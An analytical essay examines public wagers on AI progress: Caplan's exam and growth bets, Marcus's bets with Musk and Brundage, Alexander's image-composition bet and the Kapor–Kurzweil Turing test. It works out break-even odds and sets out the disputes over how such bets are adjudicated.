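An exam by a single professor also measures how well the test-taker knows that professor. Caplan took five points off GPT-4's answer about universal basic income, a regular government payment to everyone. GPT-4 wrote that such a payment might do less good than targeted charity. Caplan called this a "gross understatement" and said the real point of an experiment would be to convince supporters that the policy was misguided. A reader complained that he was penalising GPT-4 for disagreeing with his politics. Before GPT-4 came out, another reader had doubted that even Larry Summers, a former US Treasury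 secretary and Harvard economist, would get five A's out of six without taking Caplan's courses.

Because of these peculiarities, AI's success on the exam is more informative than a failure would have been. If AI had failed, Caplan could have won because it was weak at economics or only because it didn't know what he wanted. Even so, its success is weak evidence about the economy. One reader of *AI Bet!* joked that studies show little overlap between what AIs do in school and the skills they need on the job. Caplan had argued much the same about people in his book *The Case Against Education*.

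Caplan was also grading answers that could cost him money, and he knew which ones came from the AI. Bordt and von Luxburg (2023), in *ChatGPT Participates in a Computer Science Exam*, avoided this problem by copying ChatGPT's answers onto an exam sheet by hand and mixing it with 200 students' papers before grading. ChatGPT narrowly passed with 20.5 points out of 40. Several readers urged Caplan to use the same method. So far he has shown no sign of favouring himself. He gave GPT-4 an A twice and marked it higher than Barnett did, though on different answers. He also published the questions, answers and marks, so anyone could check his grading.

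### Feast or famine

Caplan's bets on growth came closer to what he and the AI optimists disagree about. In July 2023 he and Barnett bet on whether world output, adjusted for inflation, would exceed its previous peak by 30% in any single year before 2043. Caplan risks $2,000 against Barnett's $500, so Barnett's break-even probability is 20%. They measure the stakes in shares of the S&P 500, an index of large American companies, because $2,000 would be trivial in 2043 if Barnett is right.

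Barnett argued that people can copy software far more quickly than they can raise and train human workers, so an AI workforce could grow very fast and improve itself. Caplan replied that hundreds of bottlenecks, especially political ones, would get in the way. He asked how output could "more than double in a year" when building permits take a decade. His question exaggerated what Barnett needed, since the bet requires growth of only 30%.

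Caplan later made another bet with Holden Karnofsky, the co-founder of Open Philanthropy and of the charity evaluator GiveWell. Karnofsky expected AI to change the world economy dramatically but was undecided about whether the change would be good or bad. Under the terms in *My Feast-or-Famine AI Bet with Holden Karnofsky*, he wins $5,000 if, in at least one year by the end of 2044, it is plausible that real world output was either at least four times its 2024 level or at most half of it. Otherwise Caplan wins $1,000. Both sums rise with inflation. Karnofsky risks $1,000 to win $5,000, so his break-even probability is

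1,000 / (1,000 + 5,000) = 1/6 ≈ 17%.

This leaves out when Karnofsky would be paid and how much he would need the money. He can collect as soon as the result is clear, whereas Caplan has to wait until the deadline. If Karnofsky won eight years early and could earn 4% a year after inflation, his break-even probability would fall to about 13%.

On the other hand, Karnofsky would probably be much richer after a boom. Ordinary growth of 3% a year would multiply output by 1.8 by 2044. Suppose his income keeps pace with output, and a dollar is worth half as much to someone who is twice as rich. The $5,000 he would win after fourfold growth would then be worth only as much to him as about $2,260 after ordinary growth, when he would lose $1,000. His break-even probability would rise to about 31%. Money might be worth more to him after a collapse, if Caplan could still pay. Accepting the bet is therefore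 only rough evidence that he gives his side at least a one-in-six chance.

### Judging his own bet

Caplan decides whether fourfold growth or a collapse is plausible. Unlike Barnett in the exam bet, Karnofsky cannot appeal. Caplan named three backup adjudicators, beginning with Tabarrok, who name the winner only if Caplan or Karnofsky dies or becomes incapacitated. In that case, nobody pays.

The word "plausible" helps Karnofsky because he doesn't have to show that output probably reached the threshold. Caplan also promised to count unusual production that official statistics might miss, such as AIs building things in outer space for their own purposes. But the terms don't specify how likely something must be to count as plausible, and Caplan has money and his reputation at stake. He wrote that he was "humbled" by Karnofsky's trust.

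Economic measures can look more objective than they are. The writer Freddie deBoer offered a bet, quoted in Kling's *AI and the Economy*, that the economy would stay "normal" through February 2029. He argued that economic terms are "more-or-less objective and measurable", while vague terms such as AGI let people change the criteria later. DeBoer is probably right about a few years of ordinary growth, but his argument is weaker for an economy where some things become extremely cheap.

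Suppose a third of world output is manufactured goods and the rest is services. AI increases the production of goods tenfold and that of services by 20%, and the price of goods relative to services falls by 90%. Output is then 4.1 times its former level at the old prices, which means Karnofsky wins, but only 1.6 times at the new prices. Statisticians have ways to compromise between the two figures, but Caplan would still have to decide whether the higher one made fourfold growth plausible.

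### A better question with a longer wait

Economists who doubt that AI will bring explosive growth mostly point to bottlenecks, or "weak links", as Coey (2026) explains in *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other*. If AI instantly did three quarters of the work in every industry, and people spent all their time on the remaining quarter, output could at most quadruple. If AI did half the work, output could at most double. An exam doesn't measure how much work would be left for people or how quickly companies and governments would let AI do its share, both of which would affect the outcome of a bet on output.

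Karnofsky could also win for reasons unrelated to AI, such as a nuclear war or a pandemic that halved world output. One reader gave him about a 10% chance of winning and attributed much of it to war. The terms also treat a boom and a collapse as the same result, which suits Karnofsky's uncertainty, but knowing who won would not show whether AI had been good for people.

The twenty-year wait makes the bet much less useful to anyone who has to make decisions about AI before 2044, but growth in the meantime gives onlookers some evidence about who will win. To quadruple output in twenty years, the world economy has to grow by an average of 7.2% a year. If it grows at only 3% until the end of 2034, it will need 11.5% a year for the next decade, and after fifteen years at 3% it will need nearly 21%. Each year of ordinary growth should therefore lower an onlooker's estimate of Karnofsky's chances,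 though not by much at first if the onlooker expects any boom to come late.

A larger bet with a closer deadline followed in August 2026. The economist Benjamin Moll and Andrew Ho put up $240,000 against $60,000 from the philosopher William MacAskill and two others, according to Marginal Revolution's *A Big Bet on Explosive AI-Driven Growth* (2026). MacAskill's side wins if real American output per person rises at least 15% above its previous peak within a single year by the end of 2033. Its break-even probability is 20%, the same as Barnett's in his growth bet with Caplan. The result will come eleven years before the deadline for Karnofsky's bet, but it cannot substitute for the result of that bet, because world output could quadruple by 2044 without America ever having a year of 15% growth.

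## How high do Gary Marcus's bets set the bar?

Barnett and Besiroglu lost their bet because AI needed to meet only two of seven milestones. Gary Marcus has also bet on lists of milestones, but his bets require AI to meet most of the milestones on each list. Marcus, an emeritus professor of psychology at New York University, is a prominent critic of the view that current methods will soon produce AGI. He has offered Elon Musk three bets and received no answer. He also has a bet with Miles Brundage, a former OpenAI adviser, that runs to the end of 2027.

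### The offers to Musk

At the end of May 2022, Musk tweeted that AGI would most likely exist by 2029. The next day Marcus, in *Dear Elon Musk, here are five things you might want to consider*, offered to bet $100,000 that it would not. He defined AGI as a flexible, general intelligence about as resourceful and reliable as a person's. That was too vague to bet on, so he operationalised it with five tasks he had worked out with the computer scientist Ernest Davis:

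- watch a film and explain accurately what is going on, including the characters' conflicts and motives
- read a novel and reliably answer questions that go beyond the literal text
- work as a competent cook in an arbitrary kitchen
- reliably write more than 10,000 lines of bug-free code from a description in ordinary language, or by talking with someone who is not an expert
- convert arbitrary proofs from the mathematical literature into a form that software can check

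Musk would win if AI could do at least three of these in 2029. Marcus argued that one or two successes would not show that AI had become general. In June 2024 he added that a single system had to do all three.

The words "arbitrary" and "reliably" make these tasks much harder. They come from Marcus's main argument in the letter, that machine learning works well in common situations, where data is plentiful, and badly in rare ones. His example was a Tesla that had recently driven itself into a $3 million jet at a mostly empty airport.

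The technology writer Vivek Wadhwa matched the $100,000, and within days other supporters had brought the total to $500,000. Wadhwa described the wager in Duke CE as an even-money bet. Kevin Kelly, who co-founded the public betting site Long Bets, offered to host it. In *Elon Musk, these experts will bet you $500,000 that you’re wrong*, Wadhwa and Marcus (2022) argued that Musk should either accept the bet or admit that his forecasts were off-the-cuff hunches.

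Musk's silence is weak evidence that he doubted his own forecast. Half a million dollars was trivial to him, as Wadhwa and Marcus acknowledged, so he had little to gain by winning. Suppose someone in his position would accept such an offer 5% of the time if he believed his forecast and 1% of the time if he did not. The likelihood ratio of no reply is then 0.95/0.99, or about 0.96, which means silence is almost as likely from someone who believes his forecast as from someone who doubts it.

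Forecasters also thought Musk would probably have won. The Astral Codex Ten scene wiki's *Gary Marcus* reproduces a post in which the blogger Scott Alexander pointed this out and suggested that anyone else with a spare $500,000 could expect to make money by taking the bet. In January 2025, the Metaculus forecast was a 96% chance that AI would achieve at least three of the five before 2030. At that probability, Musk's side of the bet had an expected profit of $460,000.

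In April 2024 Musk guessed that AI would be smarter than any single human by around the end of 2025. Marcus challenged him again in *$10 million says we won’t see human-superior AGI*. Marcus had offered $1 million, and a supporter, Damion Hankejh, raised the offer to $10 million. This time Marcus wrote that in Musk's place he would have refused too, because Musk would lose if Marcus found one intellectual task that the best people could do and AI could not. Traders on a prediction market gave a 93% chance that Musk would not accept. Jessica Taylor, in *2025 in AI predictions*, later graded Musk's forecast "mostly false", so Musk would probably have lost the bet.

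Musk therefore ignored one bet that forecasters expected him to win and another that he would probably have lost. The offers are better evidence of what Marcus believed, since he should have offered even money only if he thought he had more than a 50% chance of winning. But making an offer carries little risk if you expect no reply, and by 2024 Marcus did not expect one.

### Eight tasks out of ten

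Brundage left OpenAI in October 2024 after six years there, most recently as senior adviser for AGI readiness. On 30 December Marcus and Brundage, in *Where will AI be at the end of 2027?*, announced a bet on ten tasks. They took them from Marcus's two challenges to Musk and left out cooking and other physical work, partly because Brundage had paid less attention to robotics. The tasks are:

1. Watch a new mainstream film, follow the plot twists, know when to laugh, summarise it without spoilers or inventions, and answer questions about the characters.
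2. Read new mainstream novels and reliably answer similar questions.
3. Write engaging short biographies and obituaries, of the quality found in the *New York Times*, without obvious fabrications.
4. Learn the basics of almost any new video game within minutes or hours, and solve original puzzles in it.
5. Write persuasive legal briefs without inventing any cases.
6. Reliably write bug-free programs of more than 10,000 lines, on the same terms as in the 2022 offer.
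7. Write Pulitzer-calibre books, both fiction and non-fiction, with little or no human involvement.
8. Write Oscar-calibre screenplays, with little or no human involvement.
9. Make paradigm-shifting, Nobel-calibre scientific discoveries, with little or no human involvement.
10. Convert arbitrary mathematical proofs into a form that software can check.

If AI can do at least eight of these by the end of 2027, Marcus will give $2,000 to a charity that Brundage chooses. Otherwise Brundage will give $20,000 to a charity that Marcus chooses. Brundage's break-even probability is

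20,000 / (20,000 + 2,000) = 10/11 ≈ 91%.

A panel of judges acceptable to both men will decide the bet. The judges may consult anyone they like and take months to decide. They can count a task as achieved even if nobody has attempted it, provided they think AI could do it for roughly $1 million of computing and ten person-weeks of work. Brundage therefore won't lose just because no company is interested in a task such as writing obituaries. The judges may allow some tailoring of a system to each task, but ten completely separate systems would not count.

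Marcus and Brundage also promised to donate their stakes whoever wins, with the winner choosing where his own money goes. This means losing costs less than the full stake. Suppose Brundage would have given away $20,000 anyway and thinks Marcus's charity does half as much good per dollar as his own. If he wins, his charity gets an extra $2,000. If he loses, Marcus's charity gets $22,000, which he values at $11,000, so he is $9,000 worse off than if he had never bet. His break-even probability falls to 9/11, or about 82%.

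Marcus needs a 9% chance of winning to break even, so accepting the bet shows only that he thought his chance was higher than that, not how much higher. In a note, Marcus and Brundage rightly advised readers not to infer Marcus's beliefs from the odds, which they said reflected Brundage's confidence.

The threshold is also much higher than the one Marcus offered Musk. If the tasks are independent and equally likely, Brundage needs about an 89% chance on each to break even, compared with 50% for Musk, who needed three of five at even odds.

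The prize-level tasks make Brundage's position even harder. If AI fails all three, it can complete at most seven tasks, and Marcus wins. Even if Brundage were certain of the other seven, he would need about a 55% chance on each of the three, assuming they are independent, to have a 91% chance of at least one success.

### Proofs and long programs

Converting proofs has the strongest public evidence in its favour. After the mathematician Daniel Litt raised concerns, Marcus and Brundage narrowed the task to proofs that rely on theorems and definitions already in formal libraries, or that need only limited extra reading to connect to them. The AI would have to convert 20 papers from different areas of mathematics without failing on any. An AI that succeeds on 95% of papers would pass that test only about 36% of the time.

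Voss (2026), in *Anthropic Mathematician Claims Riemann Hypothesis Proof Using Claude*, reports that Anthropic has produced a computer-checked proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, which mathematicians proved in the 1990s with a very long argument. The proof is impressive evidence, but it covers one famous theorem, and the task in Marcus's bet calls for a varied set of papers.

A second, even larger result came on 20 November 2026, when Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, claimed that he and the company's model Claude had proved the Riemann hypothesis, the problem Yudkowsky had once suggested to Christiano for a bet. Alpöge released the proof in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check each step. According to Radar Digital's *Claude and the Riemann hypothesis* (2026), the files passed formal checks within a day or so, including two by independent verifiers. The blogger Zvi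 Mowshowitz reported in *AI #196* that Anthropic had since used Claude to cut the proof from 17.4 million lines to 76,000. The task is to convert existing proofs, and this one was new, but a system that can write this much checkable mathematics can probably do a good deal of conversion too.

The shortened proof is also more than seven times as long as the programs in task 6. But Lean rejects any step that does not follow, and most software has no equivalent safeguard. A program can run and still do something its user did not want. Epoch AI's *How close is AI to taking my job* describes a case in which a writer at Epoch AI asked Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, to rebuild an interactive website for a complex economic model. The interface worked, but it had so many factual errors and missing parts that he could not use the result. He gave AI a 10% chance of succeeding on the first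 try by the end of 2026 and a 50% chance by late 2027.

Professional programmers have had more success. Boris Cherny, who leads Claude Code, said in January 2026 that AI was writing "pretty much 100%" of Anthropic's code, according to Observer's *Revisiting the AGI Timeline* (2026). But Anthropic's engineers can spot errors in code that a non-expert would often miss. Task 6 also doesn't specify how difficult the program must be. One reader pointed out that an operating system is far harder to write than a copy of Substack, and that 10,000 lines do much more in some programming languages than in others. AI may well be able to write some qualifying programs, but the evidence does not yet show that it can do so reliably for non-experts.

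### The everyday tasks

Tasks 1 to 5 look easier, and AI can often produce a good answer to each. Taylor thought at the end of 2025 that AI could perhaps pass the reading task. Doing these tasks consistently is harder. A reader complained that the terms did not address repeatability, so one fluke legal brief without invented cases might count.

The height of the bar depends heavily on the number of attempts. Suppose an AI invents a case in one brief out of 50. Judges who read ten of its briefs would have an 82% chance of finding nothing wrong, but judges who read 100 would have only a 13% chance. The terms don't specify how many briefs the judges should read.

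The judges can also be lenient. When a reader asked about films whose meaning viewers still argue over, Marcus replied that he would accept "hard to say" as a great answer if the AI explained the considerations on each side.

### The tasks that need a prize-level judgement

Judges of the books and screenplays have to decide whether the work deserves comparison with prize winners. One reader suggested a blind test that involved reading unfamiliar prize-winning books alongside the AI's and trying to tell which was which. AI does not seem close to passing. In late November 2026 Mowshowitz wrote that AIs "remain remarkably bad" at writing. An easier test, from *hurtling through 2026*, requires AI to create a text adventure from a one-paragraph prompt, with at least ten hours of play as good as a favourite of the genre. Two AI models agreed that this was "pretty clearly not met yet".

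The claimed proof of the Riemann hypothesis has made Task 9 a serious possibility. The Oxford mathematician James Maynard was "98 or 99 percent certain" that it was right, according to Engadget's *Anthropic employee claims to have proven the most famous math problem*. A proof would also confirm many results that mathematicians have proved by assuming the hypothesis.

The judges could still reject it. There is no Nobel Prize in mathematics, and they might not regard a proof as a scientific discovery. The harder condition to meet is "little or no human involvement". Hindustan Times' *Anthropic mathematician claims he and Claude proved Riemann Hypothesis* reports that Alpöge built on a 1969 proof of a similar statement and found a substitute for a step that does not work for whole numbers, and that Claude then worked out the crucial parts and, in his words, "far outpaced me". Six weeks of an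 expert's time would fit within the bet's allowance of ten person-weeks, but is hard to call little involvement in the discovery itself.

OpenAI's results from October may be better evidence on this condition. According to thezvi's *AI #189*, the company released solutions to 90 of the top 500 open problems in mathematics, averaging about three hours of computing per problem. But the judges would have to decide whether any of the solutions was paradigm-shifting.

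They cannot wait for a prize committee to settle the matter, because any award would come after the bet ends. The Clay Mathematics Institute, which offers $1 million for a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, waits at least two years after publication before considering an award, according to International Business Times' *Anthropic Mathematician Claims Claude Helped Prove Riemann Hypothesis*.

If the judges accept task 9 and AI fails at the books and screenplays, Brundage will need all seven of the other tasks. If AI had an independent 95% chance of completing each one, his chance of winning would be about 70%.

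### Is the bar too high?

Alexander thought from the start that Brundage had let Marcus off too easily. He agreed with Besiroglu on this in a January 2025 post, which the Astral Codex Ten scene wiki's *Miles Brundage* reproduces. To Alexander, Marcus's public statements suggested that modern AI was mostly hype, yet the bet asked for Pulitzer-quality books. He worried that AI might make a Nobel-quality discovery in 2026 but fail to write the book, and that Marcus would then claim victory over the optimists. If the Riemann proof counts as such a discovery, that was roughly the situation at the end of November 2026.

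Other readers made the related objection that almost no human can write a Pulitzer-calibre book or make a Nobel-calibre discovery, so an AI could match ordinary people at every kind of mental work and still fail these tasks.

In Marcus's defence, the bar is about as high as the claims he was answering. In 2025 Brundage still expected, "very roughly", something "pretty clearly superhuman in most respects" by the end of 2027. Musk went further on 31 August 2026, saying that AI would do anything digital at a superhuman level by the end of 2027. If Musk is right, AI should manage all ten tasks by the deadline. In *Elon Musk is on a prediction rampage*, Marcus (2026) noted that he had offered another $1 million bet and again heard nothing.

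Marcus also has a principled reason for asking for many different tasks. In *Rumors of AGI's arrival have been greatly exaggerated*, Quattrociocchi, Capraro and Marcus argue that people who say AGI has arrived confuse high scores on particular tests with the ability to cope with new situations. A varied list of tasks comes closer to testing that ability than a single benchmark does, especially if the judges use material the AI has never seen for each task.

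The bet is therefore a good test of Brundage's forecast but a poor test of Marcus's scepticism. Marcus and Brundage agreed that eight successes would be strong evidence of generality, but fewer than eight would be much weaker evidence against it. Suppose there is a 40% chance of eight successes if human-level general AI exists by the deadline, and a 1% chance if it doesn't. Eight successes would then have a likelihood ratio of 40 in favour of such AI. Fewer than eight would have a ratio of 0.60/0.99, or about 0.61, so someone who began with a 50% credence in such AI should lower it only to about 38%.

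Metaculus forecasts from January 2025 show how much the threshold matters. Forecasters gave AI a 96% chance of achieving three of the five tasks in the Musk offer before 2030, while *Who will win the bet between Gary Marcus and Miles Brundage* gave Marcus an 83% chance of beating Brundage. The Musk offer's later deadline explains some of the difference, but four of its five tasks are also on Brundage's list. Forecasters could expect Marcus to be wrong about most of his original tasks and still win the bet with Brundage.

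Marcus took more of a risk when he predicted in 2025 that no single system would solve more than four of the ten tasks by the end of that year. Five successes would have proved him wrong but would not have won Brundage the bet. Taylor graded the prediction correct. In September 2026 Marcus wrote that the number solved "still looks to be approximately zero". Alpöge's announcement came eleven weeks later, and Marcus's estimate now seems too low for the proof task at least, unless he insists on seeing the full 20-paper test.

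At Metaculus's 17%, Brundage's expected loss is about $16,260, counting only the nominal stakes. Only 54 people had contributed to that forecast, which predates the mathematical results of 2026. Those results have improved his chances, but he still needs the judges to accept at least one of the prize-level tasks, and Marcus probably remains the favourite.

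## Why do bettors dispute whether a milestone was reached?

Marcus and Brundage left the hard decisions in their bet to a panel of judges. Marcus says the judges may also rule on how general a successful AI is. Other bettors have relied on shorter terms and more goodwill. They write those terms before any machine has come close to the milestone, and the first one that does often gets there in a way they hadn't expected. The bettor who predicted the milestone would be reached then tends to read the terms loosely, while the opponent reads them strictly.

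### A three-year bet claimed after three months

In June 2022 Scott Alexander was trying to design stained-glass windows with DALL-E 2, OpenAI's new image generator. It usually drew the right objects but muddled how they fitted together. When he asked for a woman with a raven on her shoulder, one result was half woman and half raven. Researchers call the missing ability *compositionality*, which means combining parts as a description specifies.

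Alexander guessed that a slightly better language model would solve most of these problems, perhaps within months. Vitor, a commenter on his blog, thought the problems showed that such systems had no internal model of the world. He believed truly solving them was "AI-complete", or about as hard as building general intelligence, and he offered to bet.

Astral Codex Ten's *My Bet* gives Alexander's reasons for accepting the bet. Gary Marcus had published questions that the language model GPT-2 got wrong, and Alexander tried nine of them on a recent version of GPT-3. It got between five and seven right, depending on how strictly he marked it. He also tried similar questions of his own, in case OpenAI had corrected Marcus's examples by hand. He expected image generators to improve in the same way.

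Astral Codex Ten's *Now I Really Won That AI Bet* gives the terms. On 1 June 2025 the two men would test the best image generator that either could get access to, with Alexander choosing which one. They would ask it for five pictures:

- a stained-glass woman in a library, with a raven on her shoulder and a key in the raven's mouth
- an oil painting, set in a factory, of a man looking at a cat wearing a top hat
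- a digital picture of a child riding through a desert on a llama with a bell on its tail
- a 3D image of an astronaut in space holding a fox that wears lipstick
- pixel art of a farmer in a cathedral with a red basketball

The AI would get ten attempts at each of five scenes. Alexander would win $100 if it got at least three of them right "in every particular" at least once. Gwern Branwen would settle any disagreement between the bettors. These terms were better than most because they set a date, fixed the questions, limited the attempts and named an adjudicator.

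Three months later, in Astral Codex Ten's *I Won My Three Year AI Progress Bet In Three Months*, Alexander announced that Google's Imagen had drawn the cat, the llama and the basketball scenes correctly. Another Google model, Parti, had drawn two scenes correctly, and a third on its eleventh attempt. Imagen did not produce images of people, so the prompts used robots instead, a change Alexander later said he and Vitor had agreed on. He admitted that the robot in the cathedral, which wore a little hat, was only "sort of an attempt" at a farmer, but he excused this because the terms had never required a robot farmer.

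### The bell on the llama's tail

Alexander's readers objected that the pictures were not quite right. Edwin Chen, whose company Surge AI pays people to evaluate AI output, asked ten of them to judge. According to Surge AI, nine accepted the best picture of the cat. The ten split evenly on the llama, because the supposed bell looked more like a globe and might not have been attached to the animal. Nobody thought the robot looked like a farmer, and most of the basketballs looked orange.

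Surge also showed the pictures to people and asked them to guess the prompts. Nobody mentioned a bell on the llama's tail or lipstick on the fox. This was a useful check because someone who knows what a picture should contain can easily find it there. In a separate comparison, 20 raters preferred DALL-E 2's pictures for two of the five prompts, although Alexander had scored DALL-E 2 at zero. Raters also noticed that the cat prompt does not make clear who is wearing the top hat.

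Surge concluded that only the cat had clearly passed and that the bet should continue. It had no obvious reason to favour Vitor, since in its post it describes its staff as AI optimists and offers to raise the stakes on Alexander's side.

Few outsiders could repeat the test, because Google had not opened its models to the public. Marcus suggested that Google had "snookered" Alexander. Alexander replied in *Open Thread 242* that he had begged for someone to run the prompts, and that a Google employee had done exactly as he asked. Google had sent ten pictures for each prompt, and he had published four that he considered representative. His reply answers the charge against Google, but readers still had to rely on his choice of pictures. Alexander withdrew his claim and agreed to wait until 2025.

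Forecasters then had to predict the grader's judgment as well as the technology's progress. Metaculus' *In 2023, will an image model win Scott Alexander’s bet on compositionality* (2022) asked whether a model would succeed "to Edwin Chen's satisfaction", and the forecast stood at 90%. In January 2024 Chen's team accepted DALL-E 3's images of the cat and the farmer but still found no bell on the llama's tail, so the answer was no. This infuriated prediction market users, who had given Alexander a 62% chance that year.

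People who agreed that a model had passed still disagreed about its score. In late 2024, a LessWrong user gave Google's Imagen 3 four out of five in *Checking in on Scott's composition image bet with Imagen 3*. Alexander, apparently looking at the same pictures, gave it three because he could see no lipstick on the fox.

On 1 June 2025 a reader tried the prompts on ChatGPT 4o, which got all five right on the first attempt. Gwern ruled that Alexander had clearly won, though he had to attribute the basketball's colour to a yellow tint over the whole picture. Alexander asked Vitor for the $100 in his announcement.

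Alexander now thought the judges had been right to reject the earlier models, which seemed to get some scenes right by coincidence. Ten attempts left plenty of room for that. Suppose a model has a 10% chance of getting any one picture right. Its chance of at least one correct picture in ten is

1 − 0.9¹⁰ ≈ 65%,

and its chance of succeeding on three or more of the five prompts is about 77%. With only one attempt at each prompt, it would be less than 1%. A model could therefore probably win the bet even if nine in ten of its pictures were wrong.

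### What had Alexander won?

Marcus accepted that Alexander had won the bet, but not that AI had mastered compositionality. In *Scott Alexander’s Misleading Victory Lap*, he called it a "stupid bet" because a company can train a model on any prompt that has been public for years. He asked 4o to draw five characters in a row, including a three-headed bear and a doctor carrying a bicycle with no wheels, and it failed all four times. He predicted that such failures would still be easy to find at the end of 2027 and offered Alexander a new bet.

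Training on the published prompts probably does not explain 4o's success. Marcus reports that 4o also correctly drew a scientist in a nightclub holding a blue frisbee with a red basketball on top, a scene about as complicated as those in the bet. A reader of Astral Codex Ten altered a blocks example that Marcus had complained about in 2022 and got a correct picture, and also got a very good one of a horse riding a cowboy. 4o could apparently draw new scenes of roughly this difficulty, though the reader also found many errors in a more detailed scene with a watch showing 3:20.

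Marcus has a stronger case about what the result means. Alexander's 2025 post describes the bet as being about whether AI would "master image compositionality", but the terms required only three simple scenes. In 2022 Alexander was more careful, claiming only some evidence that ordinary progress would be enough. His victory post also shows 4o failing a harder request, for a fox with lipstick, a basketball, a newspaper and a raven holding a key.

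The bet is better evidence against Vitor's view than against Marcus's. Vitor had agreed that these five scenes were a fair test of something he considered nearly as hard as general intelligence, whereas Marcus had not accepted the test or given a probability for it. Vitor could still argue that 4o had not truly solved the problem, but he should expect ordinary improvements to go further than he had thought.

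### Twenty-four hours of interviews

A much older bet has far more detailed rules. In 2002 the inventor Ray Kurzweil bet the software entrepreneur Mitchell Kapor that a machine would pass the Turing test by the end of 2029. In this test, which the mathematician Alan Turing proposed in 1950, judges exchange text messages with people and a machine they can't see. The machine passes if the judges can't reliably identify it. Turing didn't specify how long the conversations should last or how expert the judges should be, so Kurzweil set out a procedure in *A wager on the Turing test* (2002).

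A committee of three runs the test. Kurzweil and Kapor each take a seat or nominate someone, and those two members choose the third. If they can't agree, the Long Now Foundation, which administers the bet, chooses someone with a middle position. The committee then appoints three judges, and three people the judges don't know to compete against the machine.

In each trial, three judges each interview four candidates, one machine and three people, for two hours per candidate, for a total of 24 hours. All the candidates may invent life stories. The judges then decide whether each candidate is human and rank the four from least to most human. To pass, the machine must convince at least two judges that it is human, and its median rank must equal or exceed the median ranks of at least two of the three people.

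Even these rules have a large gap. They require at least three trials in a session but do not specify how many the machine must pass. Suppose a machine is so convincing that the judges can only rank the candidates at random, and each judge calls the lowest-ranked candidate the machine. It would pass a single trial only about 56% of the time, because two or more of the people would often outrank it by luck. Over three trials, its chance of passing the session would be

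0.5625³ ≈ 18% if it had to pass all three,

1 − 0.4375³ ≈ 92% if it had to pass only one.

The committee will have to choose a rule, and two of its three members will represent opposite sides of the bet.

The definition of a human has also become harder to apply. Judges and competitors must be people whose intelligence no machine has enhanced, even through "the use of an external computer". This sensibly stops a judge from asking a chatbot for help during the test, but a literal reading could exclude nearly everyone who uses one at work. Kurzweil and Kapor can amend a rule that proves unfair or unworkable, but they first have to agree that it is.

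### Do the claimed passes count?

In 2014 the University of Reading said that a chatbot called Eugene Goostman had passed the Turing test by fooling 33% of judges in five-minute conversations. The Daily Dot asked whether Kapor now owed Kurzweil the $20,000 at stake in their bet. Kurzweil didn't accept the claim, although he stood to win. According to *How hard should the Turing test be?* (2014), he published a transcript that showed the chatbot's failings and said he expected a long period of dubious claims.

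*Large Language Models Pass the Turing Test* made a stronger claim in March 2025. In its experiment, each judge talked to one person and one machine and had to pick the person. Judges picked OpenAI's GPT-4.5 as the person 73% of the time and Meta's Llama 3.1 56% of the time, according to GeekWeek's *Era podrobionych ludzi. AI pierwszy raz w historii przeszła test Turinga*. *PNAS* published the study in May 2026. Popular AI's *AI passed the Turing test. The unsettling part is how* (2026) reports that GPT-5 also passed a version of the test.

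The experiment used the same basic idea as the bet but much easier conditions.

| | Kapor–Kurzweil rules | The *PNAS* experiment |
|---|---|---|
| Conversation | Two hours with each candidate | Five minutes |
| Judges | Three, appointed by the committee | Students and people recruited online |
| Candidates | One machine and three people | One machine and one person |
| To pass | Convince two of three judges, and match or outrank two of the three people | Judges cannot reliably pick the person |

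The models did well when told to adopt a humanlike persona, but did not reliably pass without that instruction. Kurzweil's rules would allow the persona, since candidates may invent who they are, though some readers may consider it cheating. The length of the conversation is a bigger problem. A machine that passes after five minutes of small talk might fail in two hours, when a judge has time to return to earlier answers, teach it a new game and see whether it gets bored.

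Headlines such as *AI has passed the Turing test* (Rao, 2026) are therefore reasonable descriptions of the experiment, but they don't mean that Kurzweil has won. Nobody appears to have announced an official session, and the bet was still open in December 2026. Kurzweil can call for a session before 2029 if he raises the money, but the foundation need not run more than two early sessions, which limits his ability to try model after model until one passes by luck. In October 2025, forecasters gave him an 85% chance on the question *Before 2030, will an AI complete the Turing Test* (Barnett, 2020).

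Even after an official result, bettors may still have a more basic dispute about what passing the test shows. Under Kurzweil's rules, a pass counts as proof of human-level intelligence, but people no longer agree that it would be. CHIA's *Beyond the Turing Test* (2026) reports that AI researchers largely abandoned the test as a formal benchmark years ago. But ZDNet Korea's *튜링테스트는 통과했지만…AI가 사람처럼 생각할 필요가 있을까* describes a *Nature* article that cites the 73% result, among other achievements, as evidence that AI already has human-level intelligence. The models in the experiment became more convincing when they imitated ordinary people instead of behaving like polished assistants. That takes skill, but it may not be the ability that Kurzweil and Kapor originally disagreed about.

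### When revenue stands in for a crash

Economic measures can also fail to match the claim a bet is meant to test. A bet on the Effective Altruism Forum about an AI market crash, due to be settled at the end of 2026, relies on thresholds for company revenue, a tempting measure because companies often announce it. But a market crash is a fall in what investors will pay for companies, which can happen while revenue rises.

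Investors might value an AI company with $10 billion in annual revenue at 40 times that, or $400 billion. If its revenue doubles to $20 billion over the next year, but investors lose confidence and will pay only eight times revenue, the company is worth $160 billion, 60% less. Its shareholders would call this a crash, but it would not qualify as one under a bet that required revenue to fall.

Conversely, a company could miss a revenue threshold for reasons that need not lower investors' opinion of it, such as cutting its prices to win customers, selling a division or changing how it counts sales made through partners.

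The word "revenue" also needs a definition. Young companies often announce *annualised* revenue, which is usually the latest month's revenue multiplied by twelve. If monthly revenue rises steadily from $1 billion in January to $2 billion in December, the company earns $18 billion over the year but can announce an annualised figure of $24 billion. If the bet's threshold is $20 billion, each bettor could cite a correct figure and claim to have won. If the company is private, outsiders may have only a leaked figure and no accounts to check it against.

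### Remedies and what they cost

Bettors can reduce most of these disputes when they write the terms, but every remedy has a price.

| Cause of dispute | Remedy | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| The letter of the terms and their purpose point to different winners | State the purpose, decide some borderline cases beforehand, and say that the written terms win any remaining conflict | Drafting takes longer, and someone may win on a technicality |
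| The public cannot check the result | Count only results that a named outsider has reproduced | A real achievement that a company keeps private does not count in time |
| The AI may have trained on the test questions | Write new questions after the model is finished, or keep them sealed until the test | The bettors cannot inspect the exact questions when they agree the odds |
| The AI gets many attempts or enormous computing time | Fix the number of attempts, the time and the budget, and publish every attempt | A slow or expensive system may fail although it has the ability |
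| The judge has an interest in the result | Appoint an outsider and a substitute, and hide which answers came from the AI | Judges cost money and may be stricter than either bettor expected |
| The measure drifts away from the claim | Use two or more measures, or let a panel replace one that has stopped working | Results become harder to predict, and the panel gains more power |

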